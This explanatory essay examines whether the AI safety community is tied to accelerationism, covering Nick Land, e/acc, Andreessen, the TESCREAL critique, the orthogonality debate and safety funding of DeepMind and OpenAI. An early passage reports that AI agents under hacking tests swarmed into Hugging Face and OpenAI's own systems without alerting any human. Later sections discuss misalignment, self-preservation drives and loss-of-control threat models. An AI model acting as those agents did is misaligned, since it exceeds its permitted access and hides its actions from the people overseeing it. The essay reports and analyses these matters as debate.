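# Whether the AI safety community is tied to accelerationism

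## What the charge says

The AI safety community consists of the researchers, funders, institutes and campaigners who work mainly to prevent catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence. Accelerationism is a family of views holding that people should speed up technological and market change. Some critics charge that the safety community, despite its apparent opposition to accelerationism, has helped those who want to build AI as fast as possible by giving AI companies ideas, money, staff, techniques and a reputation for responsibility. Defenders answer that this is implausible because safety advocates warn of catastrophe and oppose the commercial pressures that accelerationists welcome.

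### The AI safety community

The AI safety community has a varied membership. Texas Public Radio's September 2026 guide to the dispute, *The AI safety debate is confusing*, has entries for Geoffrey Hinton, a deep learning pioneer who used to work at Google; Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher; and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for mathematical work on making advanced AI safe. Many in the community belong to effective altruism (EA), a movement that began by looking for ways to reduce global poverty and later turned much of its attention to threats such as pandemics and advanced AI. Members of the AI safety community disagree about methods. Some do technical research inside AI companies, some give grants, and some want governments to step in.

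The group shares two fears. One is misuse, which is the deliberate harmful use of an AI system by people. In 2026 an attacker seeking money used open-source AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) against online shops. One tool looked for weaknesses, another exploited them and a third directed the attack. The attacker broke into at least 27 organisations, by researchers' count, and stole more than 600,000 payment-card records from two retailers. This was theft rather than a catastrophe, but safety researchers fear that AI could give the same kind of help to someone who wants to release a pathogen.

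Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of aims that its developers or users did not intend. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents' hacking skills when swarms of them worked together to break into Hugging Face, a platform for open-source software, and into OpenAI itself. They alerted no human, as Texas Public Radio recounts. No malicious user directed these agents, whereas the card thief's software did what a malicious user wanted.

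Both dangers grow with an AI system's capabilities, meaning what it can do, as distinct from whether it does what people want. A weak model gives a thief little help, and it can do little damage if its own aims are bad. The charge is serious because, if safety work makes AI systems more capable sooner, it also increases both dangers sooner.

### Accelerationism from Land to Andreessen

In 1994 Nick Land, who was teaching philosophy at the University of Warwick, opened his conference talk *Meltdown* by saying that Earth "is captured by a technocapital singularity". He set the idea out more soberly in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (Land, 2017), which starts from the difference between negative and positive feedback. A thermostat uses negative feedback to keep a room's temperature roughly constant, turning the heating down when the room gets too warm. Positive feedback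 amplifies change. Commerce pays for industry, industry gives commerce more to sell, and the extra sales pay for more industry, with nothing inside the loop to slow it. Land identifies capitalism with this loop. He thinks it has no purpose beyond its own growth, and that mankind is "its temporary host, not its master". Epoch Magazine explains that, on this view, the usual subjects of economic history, such as trade, empire, labour and law, are surface effects.

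Technocapital means technology and markets as a single self-reinforcing process that no one steers. Suppose three firms sell competing AI models, and the head of each would be glad if all three spent six more months testing the next one. None of them can be sure the others will wait, and a firm that waits alone will lose customers to whichever rival has the better product. Investors will follow the customers, leaving the cautious firm with less to spend on the next round of chips. So none of them waits, the revenue pays for a still more capable model, and the firms face the same choice again with more money at stake. Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist, mocked the same reasoning applied to countries in a speech in September 2026: "Oh, we have to do this or China wins."

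Economists would call the example a coordination problem, and these sometimes have remedies, such as a contract, law or treaty. Safety advocates who call for regulation hope such remedies will work. Land expects the process to move too fast for them, and he would not regret that.

The name "accelerationism" came later. The academic Benjamin Noys coined it in 2008 as a critical term, according to the New Yorker article *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026). The New Yorker says he had Land in mind, while e-flux reports a definition that covers the French philosophers of the 1970s on whom Land drew. Leftists then used the word for the hope that unfettered technology would bring about an automated socialism, and neo-Nazis used it for the plan to hasten social collapse through terrorism. Neither use has much to do with AI safety.

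The version that does is effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement, prominent since 2023, whose members want companies to develop AI fast and with few restrictions. Its name is a play on effective altruism. A pseudonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced it in May 2022, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*; *Forbes* later identified him as the physicist Guillaume Verdon. That July Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) published the reasoning in point form as *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. It runs from physics to politics in a few steps:

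1. The universe favours arrangements of matter that are better at capturing energy and using it up, which is why life arose and why it replicates.
2. Intelligence is a faster way of doing the same thing, and so is a market, which moves resources towards the companies that are useful to civilisation. Capitalism is therefore "a form of intelligence", a thought that the two writers credit to Land.
3. Regulators have only crude models of a system this complicated, and they suppress the variety that lets it adapt.
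4. People should therefore leave the process alone and help it go faster.

The last step of the argument is the weak one, because the fact that the universe tends towards something is no reason to want it. In a reply beneath the notes, one reader gave the example of a doctor who refuses to treat a patient's cancer on the grounds that her decay is the will of the universe.

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture-capital firm a16z, then brought these ideas to a much larger audience with *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023). He takes the phrase "techno-capital machine" from Land, defines accelerationism as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development", and names Land, Beff Jezos and bayeslord among his patron saints. But while Land describes a process that uses people and then leaves them behind, Andreessen insists that the machine "works for us".

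Andreessen opposes caution on moral grounds. He argues that AI could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and much else, so any slowing of AI will lead to preventable deaths, which he calls "a form of murder". This argument holds only if fast AI development does not itself kill a great many people. He had argued in an earlier post that such fears were overblown. In the manifesto he mostly names the opposition without arguing against it, listing "existential risk" first among the labels for what he calls a six-decade "demoralization campaign" against technology.

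The dislike goes back to the beginning of e/acc. In *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), a diyhpl.us transcript of an online audio discussion, Jezos recalls how the founders met, "started ripping on EAs and AI safety" and "bonded over that".

### Four meanings of "tie"

Each camp regards the other as an opponent, so anyone who alleges a tie must mean something other than friendship. The charge has at least four possible meanings, and people arguing about it often switch between them.

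1. Shared ideas. The two groups might hold the same underlying beliefs, for instance that machines will soon surpass people and that this will decide the whole future. Critics who use the acronym TESCREAL, for a bundle of ideologies from which they derive both movements, make a claim of this kind.
2. Shared money and people. The same donors and staff might turn up on both sides, or safety donors might have paid for companies that now race. Holden Karnofsky founded Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which funds AI safety work. He now works at Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, and is married to one of its co-founders.
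3. An effect on the speed of AI. Capabilities might have arrived sooner because of something the safety community did.
4. Usefulness as cover. Companies might gain from having safety people around, or from their warnings, because these make the companies look responsible or draw attention away from other problems. Some researchers in AI ethics argue that talk of a hypothetical superintelligence distracts from harms that AI is already causing.

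A safety researcher can sincerely and publicly oppose fast AI development and still speed it up. Suppose she works out how to stop a chatbot from ignoring its instructions, because a system that ignores people is dangerous. Her work also makes the chatbot a better product, so the company sells more of it and uses the revenue to build a larger model. Critics think something close to this happened with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people prefer.

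A safety advocate's stated opposition to accelerationism is good evidence about what she wants, and it counts against the claim that she secretly shares the accelerationists' goals. It has almost no bearing on whether AI came sooner because of her. It also does little to answer the charge that she gives AI companies cover, since a company can show its safety team to a legislature whatever the team thinks of the company. Nor do a donor's good intentions change where the money went. The usual defence, "we are against them", is true of a great many safety advocates, but it answers only some versions of the charge.

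The accelerationists' hostility is somewhat better evidence, because they care about speed and have a motive to notice who slows them down. If the safety community had greatly sped up AI progress, one might expect Andreessen to be less hostile to it. But he could easily be wrong about its net effect, because a proposed regulation is easy to see and resent, while a training method that came out of a safety team looks like ordinary progress to outsiders.

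### How much faster

The claim that the safety community sped AI up is about its counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if the community had acted differently. Suppose a researcher publishes a training method in January that others would have published in July. She has brought progress forward by at most six months, however important the method is. The same limit applies to the consequences, since investors who got excited in the spring would otherwise have got excited in the autumn.

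The true figure may be smaller. If the next model needs both her method and a new chip that goes on sale in May, developers can start on the model in May with her help and in July without it, so she saves them two months. If the chip comes out in September, she saves them no time. The limit does not hold if the later inventors would have kept the method secret, because everyone else would have had to wait past July.

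Nobody can observe what would have happened if a safety researcher had stayed silent, so any estimate of the time saved has to rest on indirect signs, such as whether other teams were working on the same problem and how close they were. Critics who only list what safety researchers invented show that those researchers contributed, but not how much time their work saved.

Belief in technocapital is hard to reconcile with the charge. Someone who thinks that rivals fill every gap must also think that no single group, including the safety community, can do much to hasten AI. The same reasoning applies to a safety researcher who justifies her job at an AI company by saying that somebody else would do it if she didn't. She may be right, but then she cannot claim much credit if the company becomes more careful, unless she can say what she does that her replacement would not.

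### More than two sides

The charge is still based on a two-sided picture from the early quarrel between e/acc and the effective altruists. The dispute of September 2026 did not fit that picture. On September 8, the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, publicly resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other heads of AI companies then called for a slowdown. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, argued against one.

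Texas Public Radio distinguishes e/acc from another group that favors acceleration, the "tech right", which wants AI unregulated largely to keep the United States ahead of China. The populist right, including Bannon and the broadcaster Tucker Carlson, worries about jobs, child safety, religious values and the power of technology companies. Bannon shared a platform that month with Bernie Sanders, the socialist senator. Sanders wants an immediate pause, a permanent ban on superintelligence and a treaty with China, while Bannon wants a slower pace, a national regulator and no American AI technology for China. Neither man came to the subject through AI safety, so the safety community does not speak for everyone who wants AI slowed.

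The AI ethics camp worries about bias, surveillance, the treatment of workers and the concentration of power in technology companies. Timnit Gebru, who formerly co-led Google's Ethical AI team, is a prominent member. The complaint about distraction comes from this camp, so some of the safety community's sharpest critics also oppose accelerationism. Another group regards AI as a normal technology and rejects both utopian and apocalyptic stories about it.

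Texas Public Radio also divides the safety community into "safetyists", who do research and campaign for regulation, and effective altruists, who mostly provide the money. This distinction is hard to maintain. The outlet places Yudkowsky among the effective altruists, although he is known for research and advocacy. It also places Amodei there, as someone people consider aligned with the movement, and he runs one of the companies in the race. Evidence tying his company to the acceleration of AI would not automatically count against Hinton, or against Coxon, who quit that company over its speed.

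## Whether the two camps share a worldview

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres have made the most ambitious case that safety advocates and accelerationists think alike. In a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*, they asked why AI companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a single system that could do almost any intellectual task. Torres accepts that profit is part of the reason. The two writers attribute the rest to seven overlapping ideologies, which they call the TESCREAL bundle after their initials.

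### The seven ideologies

Globaia, which has published a digest of the paper, and Torres, in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, explain the letters roughly as follows:

- Transhumanism is the belief that people should use technology to remake themselves, with much longer lives and much better minds.
- Extropianism was the first organised form of transhumanism. It dates from the late 1980s and was strongly libertarian.
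- Singularitarianism is the expectation that AI will improve itself until change becomes too fast for people to follow.
- Cosmism, in its modern version, is the hope that our descendants, many of them digital, will spread through space and re-engineer it.
- Rationalism is the programme of a community that grew up around LessWrong, a website that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Its members study how to reason better, and many of them decided early on that AI would matter more than almost anything else.
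- Effective altruism supplies both the second E and the A.
- Longtermism grew out of effective altruism. Longtermists think that the effects of our actions on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

Longtermist arguments also involve very large numbers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has estimated that the accessible universe could hold 10^58 digital people. If he is right, raising the odds of such a future by one part in a trillion trillion is worth 10^34 lives in expectation, far more than the number of people now alive.

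Gebru and Torres trace the bundle back to twentieth-century eugenics through the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and presided over the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Early eugenicists wanted to control who had children, while transhumanists want individuals to be free to enhance themselves, but Gebru and Torres regard transhumanism as a second wave of the same project. For the period after Huxley, their case rests largely on the same people reappearing. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were both active Extropians in the 1990s. Bostrom later co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, and both men then did much to start the worry about AI. *TESCREAL*, a later reference entry by Torres, adds nineteenth-century Russian Cosmism to the bundle's ancestors.

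The two writers think prejudices were passed down through the same lineage. They note that Bostrom's 2002 list of threats to humanity's future includes "dysgenic pressures", the fear that less intelligent people will have more children than intelligent ones. They also cite a former effective altruist who said the Centre for Effective Altruism had tested a system that scored members of the movement and took points off for an IQ below 120.

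Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, draws on this genealogy to explain why safety researchers say so little about racism. Silva had language models sort 69,290 conference papers from 2020 to 2025. The share on safety grew from 0.5% to 6.4%, but only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. The sorting rules account for some of this low number. Each paper could go into only one class, and Silva defined AI ethics as the class for discrimination and other harms to people, so a paper about racial harm would usually have been classed there. The count shows that AI safety and AI ethics cover separate subjects, but it can't show that eugenics is the reason.

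### Utopia and extinction

Two beliefs about AGI connect the ideologies to AI companies. One is that AGI will bring abundance, very long lives and the settlement of space if it does what people want, and the other is that it will kill everyone if it doesn't. Gebru and Torres call these "two sides of the same coin", because they think both beliefs lead to the same laboratories. People who expect paradise want AGI soon, while those who expect a careless developer to destroy the world may decide that a careful one should build AGI first, and raise money for it. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, explains that in Gebru and Torres's view this lets companies racing towards AGI describe themselves as safety organisations and escape blame for the products they sell now. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from the research institute that Gebru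 founded, makes the same complaint about "the language of 'safety'".

The second half of that argument holds only if a careful developer would succeed, and many safety advocates reject that premise. Yudkowsky thinks that anyone who builds AGI under present conditions will kill everybody, and he wants nobody to build it. For him, the fear of extinction doesn't justify the same project as the hope of utopia. It does for people who think the danger is serious but manageable and who expect a rival to build AGI anyway, some of whom run companies.

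Gebru and Torres also make an argument that doesn't depend on tracing these ideologies back to eugenics. An engineer can test a bridge because she knows what load it has to carry. A system that is supposed to do anything has no defined use, so nobody can design tests for what it should and shouldn't do. They conclude that developers should build systems with a definite scope. Many people in AI safety would accept much of this argument.

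### A family dispute

Torres wrote about e/acc in the Truthdig article *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, shortly after OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023 and rehired him within a week. Journalists had described the episode as a fight between effective altruists and accelerationists, but Torres calls the quarrel a family dispute.

The essay describes the differences fairly. Guillaume Verdon, the physicist behind e/acc, puts the probability of an AGI catastrophe at "zero or near zero", while many longtermists fear one. Longtermists want governments to regulate AGI. Most accelerationists would rather have a thousand competing AGIs keep each other in check, which Torres compares to the gun lobby's argument that good guys with guns stop bad guys with guns. Their stated ultimate goals also differ. Verdon wants civilisation to use as much energy as it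 can, while longtermists want as much value as possible, which might mean happy experiences.

But Torres considers the similarities much larger. Both groups hope for an enormous population spread across the galaxies, and neither insists that it be biological. William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, worries that technological stagnation could raise the risk of extinction, and Verdon says that stagnation is far more dangerous than growth. Verdon has also said that "EA and e/acc align on quite a few things". Torres concludes that on a five-foot map of ideologies the two would be about an inch apart, with AI ethics three feet away.

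Some of the best evidence that the two camps share a worldview comes from Yudkowsky's biography. He is now the most famous opponent of AGI, but his Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and its stated mission was to accelerate progress towards AI. He could change sides without giving up most of what he believed about minds, technology or the future. Still, the change from trying to build AGI to trying to ban it is an important one.

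In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared one text from each of three camps: MIRI's *The Problem*, Marc Andreessen's techno-optimist manifesto and DAIR's research philosophy. They found that the imagined futures "diverge sharply". MIRI puts survival first and asks for an international "off switch", while Andreessen wants expansion and treats regulators as the enemy. But MIRI and Andreessen both expect AI to transform everything, for good or ill, and DAIR's researchers do not, which also gives Torres some support. One text per camp is a small sample, though, and MIRI is near the pessimistic end of the safety community. A text from Anthropic might have been much closer to Andreessen's.

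### What common ancestry can show

Ozy Brennan answered Torres in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in Asterisk, a magazine with close links to effective altruism. Brennan concedes that the concept is useful to outsiders. Yudkowsky and Andreessen disagree about almost everything, but they can argue only because both assume that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon get strange and that intelligences descended from us should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats. A medieval peasant would correctly notice that both parties take voting and free criticism of rulers for granted, but he would not learn from this how either party proposes to run the country.

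Brennan argues that Torres confuses the premises of a conversation with the beliefs of the people in it. An effective altruist may worry about AI and have no interest in becoming posthuman. Torres's definition makes this confusion easy because it counts anyone with links to more than one of the ideologies as a TESCREAList. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, has said, "I've never in my life met a cosmist; apparently I'm great friends with them."

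A common origin is poor evidence of common aims. German social democrats and communists both came out of the Marxist workers' movement, quoted the same books and hoped for the end of capitalism. But in January 1919 a social democratic government sent troops against a communist rising in Berlin. A historian needs the common origin to explain why the two sides talked as they did, but it would have misled anyone who used it to choose a side.

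*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of what AI executives say, describes longtermism as a doctrine that can support opposing views of the AI industry. It can lead people to criticise the industry because of the risk of extinction, or persuade them that humanity's long-term future requires AGI.

How far apart two positions look also depends on what is being compared. Torres compares hopes for the distant future. On AI policy for the next ten years, Andreessen wants no restrictions and Yudkowsky wants a ban. Brennan points out that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. That position is close to Yudkowsky's and far from Andreessen's, and near-term policy is the comparison that matters for whether AI arrives sooner.

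Torres may even understate the disagreement by saying that it is mainly about how dangerous AGI is. Suppose humanity has a billion years ahead of it, all equally good. Delaying AGI by ten years then loses at most ten of those years, or one part in a hundred million. A longtermist should accept the delay if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than that. Even someone who puts the danger at one in a million should therefore wait, if waiting would remove most of that danger. Bostrom made the general point in 2003. The same reasoning could still favor delay on Verdon's estimate of "near zero", unless he means less than about one in a hundred million.

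Since Verdon draws the opposite conclusion, he presumably also thinks that delay wouldn't make AI safer, or that it carries a danger of its own, such as permanent stagnation. Andreessen has a different reason for haste, which is closer to common sense than to the bundle. He argues that slower AI development means more deaths among patients and crash victims in the next few years. A strict longtermist would give those people little weight beside the trillions to come.

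### Whether intelligence brings its own values

The doctrines differ most over what goals a very intelligent machine would have. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which he set out in 2012, is that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. For example, a planning program might have one part that predicts what each possible action would lead to and another that ranks the outcomes. Better predictions make the program more capable whatever the ranking is, but if it ranks postage stamps above cures for malaria, they won't change that.

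The thesis is only about what is possible. It doesn't show that real AI systems will have bad goals, and good goals might turn out to be easy to instil. But it does mean developers can't assume that a dangerously intelligent system will have them just because it is intelligent.

Nick Land rejects the orthogonality thesis. In *Against Orthogonality*, a blog post that Pollack quotes in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, he objects to treating values as "transcendent in relation to intelligence", as though they had to come from outside it. He starts from an argument his opponents accept, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's claim that nearly any goal gives a system reasons to keep itself running, gather resources and improve its own abilities. Bostrom regards these drives as means to whatever goal a system has, but Land thinks they are the only real ends. In nature, he says, everything that creatures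 value for its own sake began as a means to survival and grew out of proportion. He also argues that a machine devoted to improving its own intelligence will beat any machine held back by an outside goal.

The last step is doubtful. A machine that wants postage stamps also has reason to become more intelligent, since intelligence gets it more stamps. It can put off printing any until it has outgrown its rivals. Competition would then favour machines that act, at least for a while, as if they cared only about intelligence, but it wouldn't make intelligence their only goal. Land's argument works only if the competition never ends, because a machine with no rivals left to fear could start printing stamps.

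Land also has an argument about what we ought to want. He imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would make him far more intelligent but might change his values in ways he can't foresee. Gandhi must either take it or refuse, and Land thinks refusing is self-defeating, because a person who refuses is relying on something other than intelligence to judge what is right. But Gandhi could also look for a slower way to get smarter, or first think hard about which changes of mind he would be glad of afterwards. A middle position between Land and Bostrom is also possible, in which learning more tends to change what a mind values but doesn't lead every mind to the same values.

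These arguments rest on an old distinction between what is and what ought to be. Urbanomic, a publisher of philosophy in Land's tradition, has published an essay on this distinction that compares the orthogonalists with the "neorationalists", philosophers who hold that a true intelligence must be able to revise its own goals indefinitely. The two schools disagree about a great deal, but both deny that facts about intelligence can settle what is worth wanting. Torres agrees with them on this, and objects to Verdon's appeal to the will of the universe for the same reason.

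Land and Bostrom's disagreement matters for deciding whether to steer AI. If Land is right, an AI future that no one steers will contain the only values there ever were, in a purer form, and trying to give machines human preferences is a waste of time. Bostrom's view implies that such a future will contain whatever goals happened to prevail, and that there is no reason to expect them to be worth anything to us.

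Land can accept a world without people, but most members of e/acc can't fully accept one. Verdon and a colleague have called the loss of consciousness from the universe "the absolute worst outcome". But if unconscious machines capture energy more efficiently than conscious ones, the process e/acc wants to hasten will favor the unconscious machines. Its members need a reason to believe that it won't, and the laws of thermodynamics don't give them one. Bostrom has worried for years that consciousness could be lost in this way.

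### Scott Alexander's answer to Land

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, a central figure among the rationalists, discussed Land in his 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch*. He uses Moloch, the god who demands child sacrifice, as a symbol of competition that forces everyone to give up something they value.

His clearest case is a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but the waste from each one lowers every farm's monthly earnings by $1. If all thousand pollute, nobody earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month, so if every owner runs one, they each make $700. If one owner then switches his filter off, he saves $300 and loses $1 to his own pollution, so he makes $999 while everyone else makes $699. Each owner earns more by switching off, however many others have done so, but if they all do it, their earnings fall back to zero.

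Alexander gives four reasons why the world isn't already like the ruined lake. Sometimes there are resources to spare, so people can be wasteful or kind. Physical limits also help, since an employer can't make staff work twenty hours a day for long. Companies and governments have to please customers and voters, up to a point, and people can coordinate through laws and agreements. He thinks technology will weaken several of these protections. For example, a machine that needs no sleep removes a physical limit. Competition might eventually produce a rich and busy economy with no one in it to enjoy it, a possibility he takes from Bostrom.

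Alexander's account of where competition leads is very close to Land's, but they disagree about what to do. Land thinks people should submit to the selection process, which he personifies as a god called Gnon. Alexander replies that submitting gains people nothing, and that a process's strength is no reason to worship it. In the competition he calls Moloch, people gain power by giving up what they love most, and rivals will keep doing the same until nobody has anything left to give up. Read this way, the essay is a direct answer to Land from inside the bundle, and it shows that a person can believe in something like technocapital and hate it.

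Alexander's remedy is less helpful to defenders of the safety community. He doubts that ordinary coordination can last indefinitely, so he hopes for a superintelligence with human values that is strong enough to end the competition. This illustrates Gebru and Torres's argument very well, because the fear of a ruined future becomes a reason to build the most powerful machine imaginable, as long as the right people build it. Since 2014, other safety advocates have put their hopes in treaties and pauses instead, which rely on ordinary coordination.

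### Losing control without a takeover

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues turned a similar worry into a systematic argument that people could lose control of their future even if no misaligned AI system seizes power. Older accounts of AI catastrophe usually involve such a seizure.

They begin by asking why economies and states serve people as well as they do. Part of the reason is that people vote and choose what to buy, and part is that these institutions have needed them. A company must pay workers because it can't run without them, and the workers then have money to spend on what they want. A state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. If AI does all those jobs better and more cheaply, these institutions will no longer need people and will face much less pressure to keep them content. Something similar has happened in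 some oil states, where rulers who live on oil revenue can ignore citizens whose taxes they don't need.

This result can come about without anyone intending it. A manager replaces staff with AI to keep up with her competitors, and a minister lets AI draft policy to get it done faster. Each loss of human influence makes the next one harder to resist, because companies that no longer depend on human workers can spend their money on shaping law and culture. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss could be permanent, leaving people unable to recover control or even to secure what they need to live. They also think that making each AI system do what its user asks would not prevent this, because the users themselves are under pressure.

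This is a forecast, and the paper acknowledges gaps in it. People who own shares might stay rich without working, and voters could tax AI companies while they still have the power to do so. But it is important evidence on the charge of a shared worldview, because it shows safety researchers objecting to the loop of technology and markets itself, even if every AI system works as its makers intended. Land would recognise the process they describe but would not see it as a problem.

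### Markets, except for AI

Not everyone in the community thinks like that. Torres claims that longtermists are pro-capitalist and broadly libertarian, except on AGI and a few other dangerous technologies. When a Twitter user asked what to call someone who is e/acc about everything except nuclear weapons, bioweapons, AI-enabled warfare and authoritarian surveillance, Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied, "Last I checked, the term for that kind of e/acc is 'doomer.'" Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced Altman as head of OpenAI, has said that he is basically e/acc about everything except trying to build human-level AI.

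In AI, people like Bensinger and Shear oppose the commercial forces that accelerationists welcome, but they have no objection to markets as a way to make solar panels or vaccines, and they might well join Andreessen in wanting houses and power stations built faster. The usual defence of the safety community, that it opposes those forces, is therefore only partly true of them. Their exception for AI isn't arbitrary, because they fear that an error with AI could kill everyone, which an error with a solar panel would not. But it leaves them with less in common with critiques such as *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), which chiefly criticises e/acc for its "blind faith in markets" and whose remedy would have to reach well beyond AI.

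Two remarks on social media are not enough evidence to describe several thousand people, and surveys suggest a slightly different picture. Rethink Priorities, a research group that regularly surveys effective altruists, has found that a large majority place themselves on the left or centre-left and that a small minority are libertarians. This fits poorly with Torres's label "libertarian", although a person can vote for the left and still like markets. The findings also cover effective altruists in general, most of whom don't work on AI.

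AE Studio, a software company that does some alignment research, surveyed more than a hundred alignment researchers in 2024. They were volunteers, so people with strong opinions or time to spare may be over-represented. Most did not agree that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals. Most also did not agree that researchers should refrain from alignment work that might advance capabilities. These answers don't show what the respondents think of capitalism, and a researcher could give them while wanting AI to slow down. But they do suggest that many people in the field would accept some acceleration for the sake of safety research.

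## How safety money and people helped found the AI companies

Gebru and Torres claim that fear of AGI and hope for AGI lead people to the same laboratories. The histories of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic are the obvious place to check this. Scott Alexander, who belongs to the safety community, acknowledged on his blog Astral Codex Ten in 2022 that safety advocates had started the best AI companies "for AI safety related reasons". He is right about the motives of many founders. How much the community's help mattered is harder to say, and it varies by company.

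### DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Legg had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligence and worried about its dangers before most people had heard of the idea. Hassabis has said that a laboratory approaching superintelligence might do best to stop improving its systems and study them in minute detail, with help from the world's best mathematicians. Alexander guesses that the founders hoped to gather the talent in one careful organisation so nobody would need to race.

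In 2010, Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, was one of the few investors who might listen to a proposal to build AGI. He funded the Singularity Summit, an annual AI conference that Yudkowsky hosted. Hassabis met him there, according to LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people. Business Insider, drawing on the *New York Times*, recounts that Hassabis had spent a year preparing and opened with chess, which he knew Thiel loved. Thiel agreed to meet DeepMind's three founders the next day and later invested about $2.25 million, the company's first significant funding.

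That figure rests on the newspaper's reporting, but the size of Thiel's eventual stake is on public record. Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders* takes its numbers from the company's annual return to the British register. When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, Thiel's venture firm, Founders Fund, owned 4,490,487 of the 16,406,358 shares. That is 27%, compared with 21% for Hassabis. If Google paid around $600 million, as Pulse reports, and every share fetched the same price, Founders Fund received about $164 million. (It may well have put in more than the first $2.25 million by then.)

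So the safety community mainly helped DeepMind by making an introduction. Some of its money followed, since LittleSis also lists Jaan Tallinn among DeepMind's owners, along with Elon Musk and the venture firm Horizons Ventures. Tallinn is an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype and became one of the largest donors to AI safety.

Trusted Reviews' *What is Google DeepMind?* recounts that the founders insisted on an ethics and safety board and a ban on military use. They were trying to make their safety concerns binding on Google. Hassabis hadn't been keen to sell. But DeepMind was short of money and he was tired of raising it, according to a review of Sebastian Mallaby's history of the company, *The Infinity Machine* (2026). By 2022 Alexander thought Google was taking away the laboratory's autonomy.

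### OpenAI

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. The email became public years later, in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Altman and Musk launched OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015, with pledges of $1 billion from a group that included Musk and Thiel. Safety-minded people had founded DeepMind, partly to avoid a race if Alexander is right. Google's ownership of it then gave other people with similar worries a reason to start a second laboratory. Alexander thinks the founding of OpenAI probably did start a race, and says he still hasn't worked out what the founders were thinking.

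The community's largest gift to OpenAI came fifteen months later. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) describes a grant of $30 million, paid at $10 million a year. Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, lists the same sum. As part of the arrangement, Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board and shared responsibility for overseeing its safety and governance work.

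When Open Philanthropy funded OpenAI, it wrote that most of OpenAI's work was advancing the state of the art, and it counted this in OpenAI's favour. It wanted to get close to a company that employed top researchers and was explicitly trying to build transformative AI, because it thought safety research would need to be done at such companies and would gain respectability from them. It also reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within twenty years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any group that worked only on reducing risk.

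OpenAI had originally asked about money for safety research, but Open Philanthropy gave it general support, which it could spend on anything. That October, Open Philanthropy also gave the Machine Intelligence Research Institute $3.75 million over three years, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support* (2017). OpenAI, which was building AI, received eight times as much as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the best-known institute warning about AI.

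People at Open Philanthropy and OpenAI were also personally close. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed all this. These ties would have made it hard for Open Philanthropy to conclude that OpenAI was dangerous, though they don't show that its reasoning was insincere.

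People still disagree about whether the board seat was worth the money. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in the forum discussion *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?* (2023) that the grant was quite likely the best Open Philanthropy had ever made, because its purpose was to get the seat and build a relationship. In an interview quoted in the same discussion, Karnofsky says the seat let his organisation help with governance "at a crucial early time", and acknowledges that some people think OpenAI has made the world worse.

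Greenblatt wrote that in July 2023. Karnofsky had left the board in 2021, the same year that Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined it. In November 2023 she voted with the majority to fire Altman, and she lost her own seat when he came back. The firing was the time to use any lasting power the grant had bought over OpenAI, and the attempt failed within a week.

### Altman's remark about Yudkowsky

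On 3 February 2023 Altman posted that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (reprinted in the newsletter Smoking Robot, 2023). Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had got many people in Altman's circle interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind find funding when AGI was far outside respectable opinion, and had been "critical in the decision to start openai".

Critics often quote this, and parts of it are good evidence, because Altman knows what interested him in AGI and was present when people decided to start OpenAI. He had no direct part in DeepMind's funding, but the story of Hassabis and Thiel at Yudkowsky's conference supports what he said about it.

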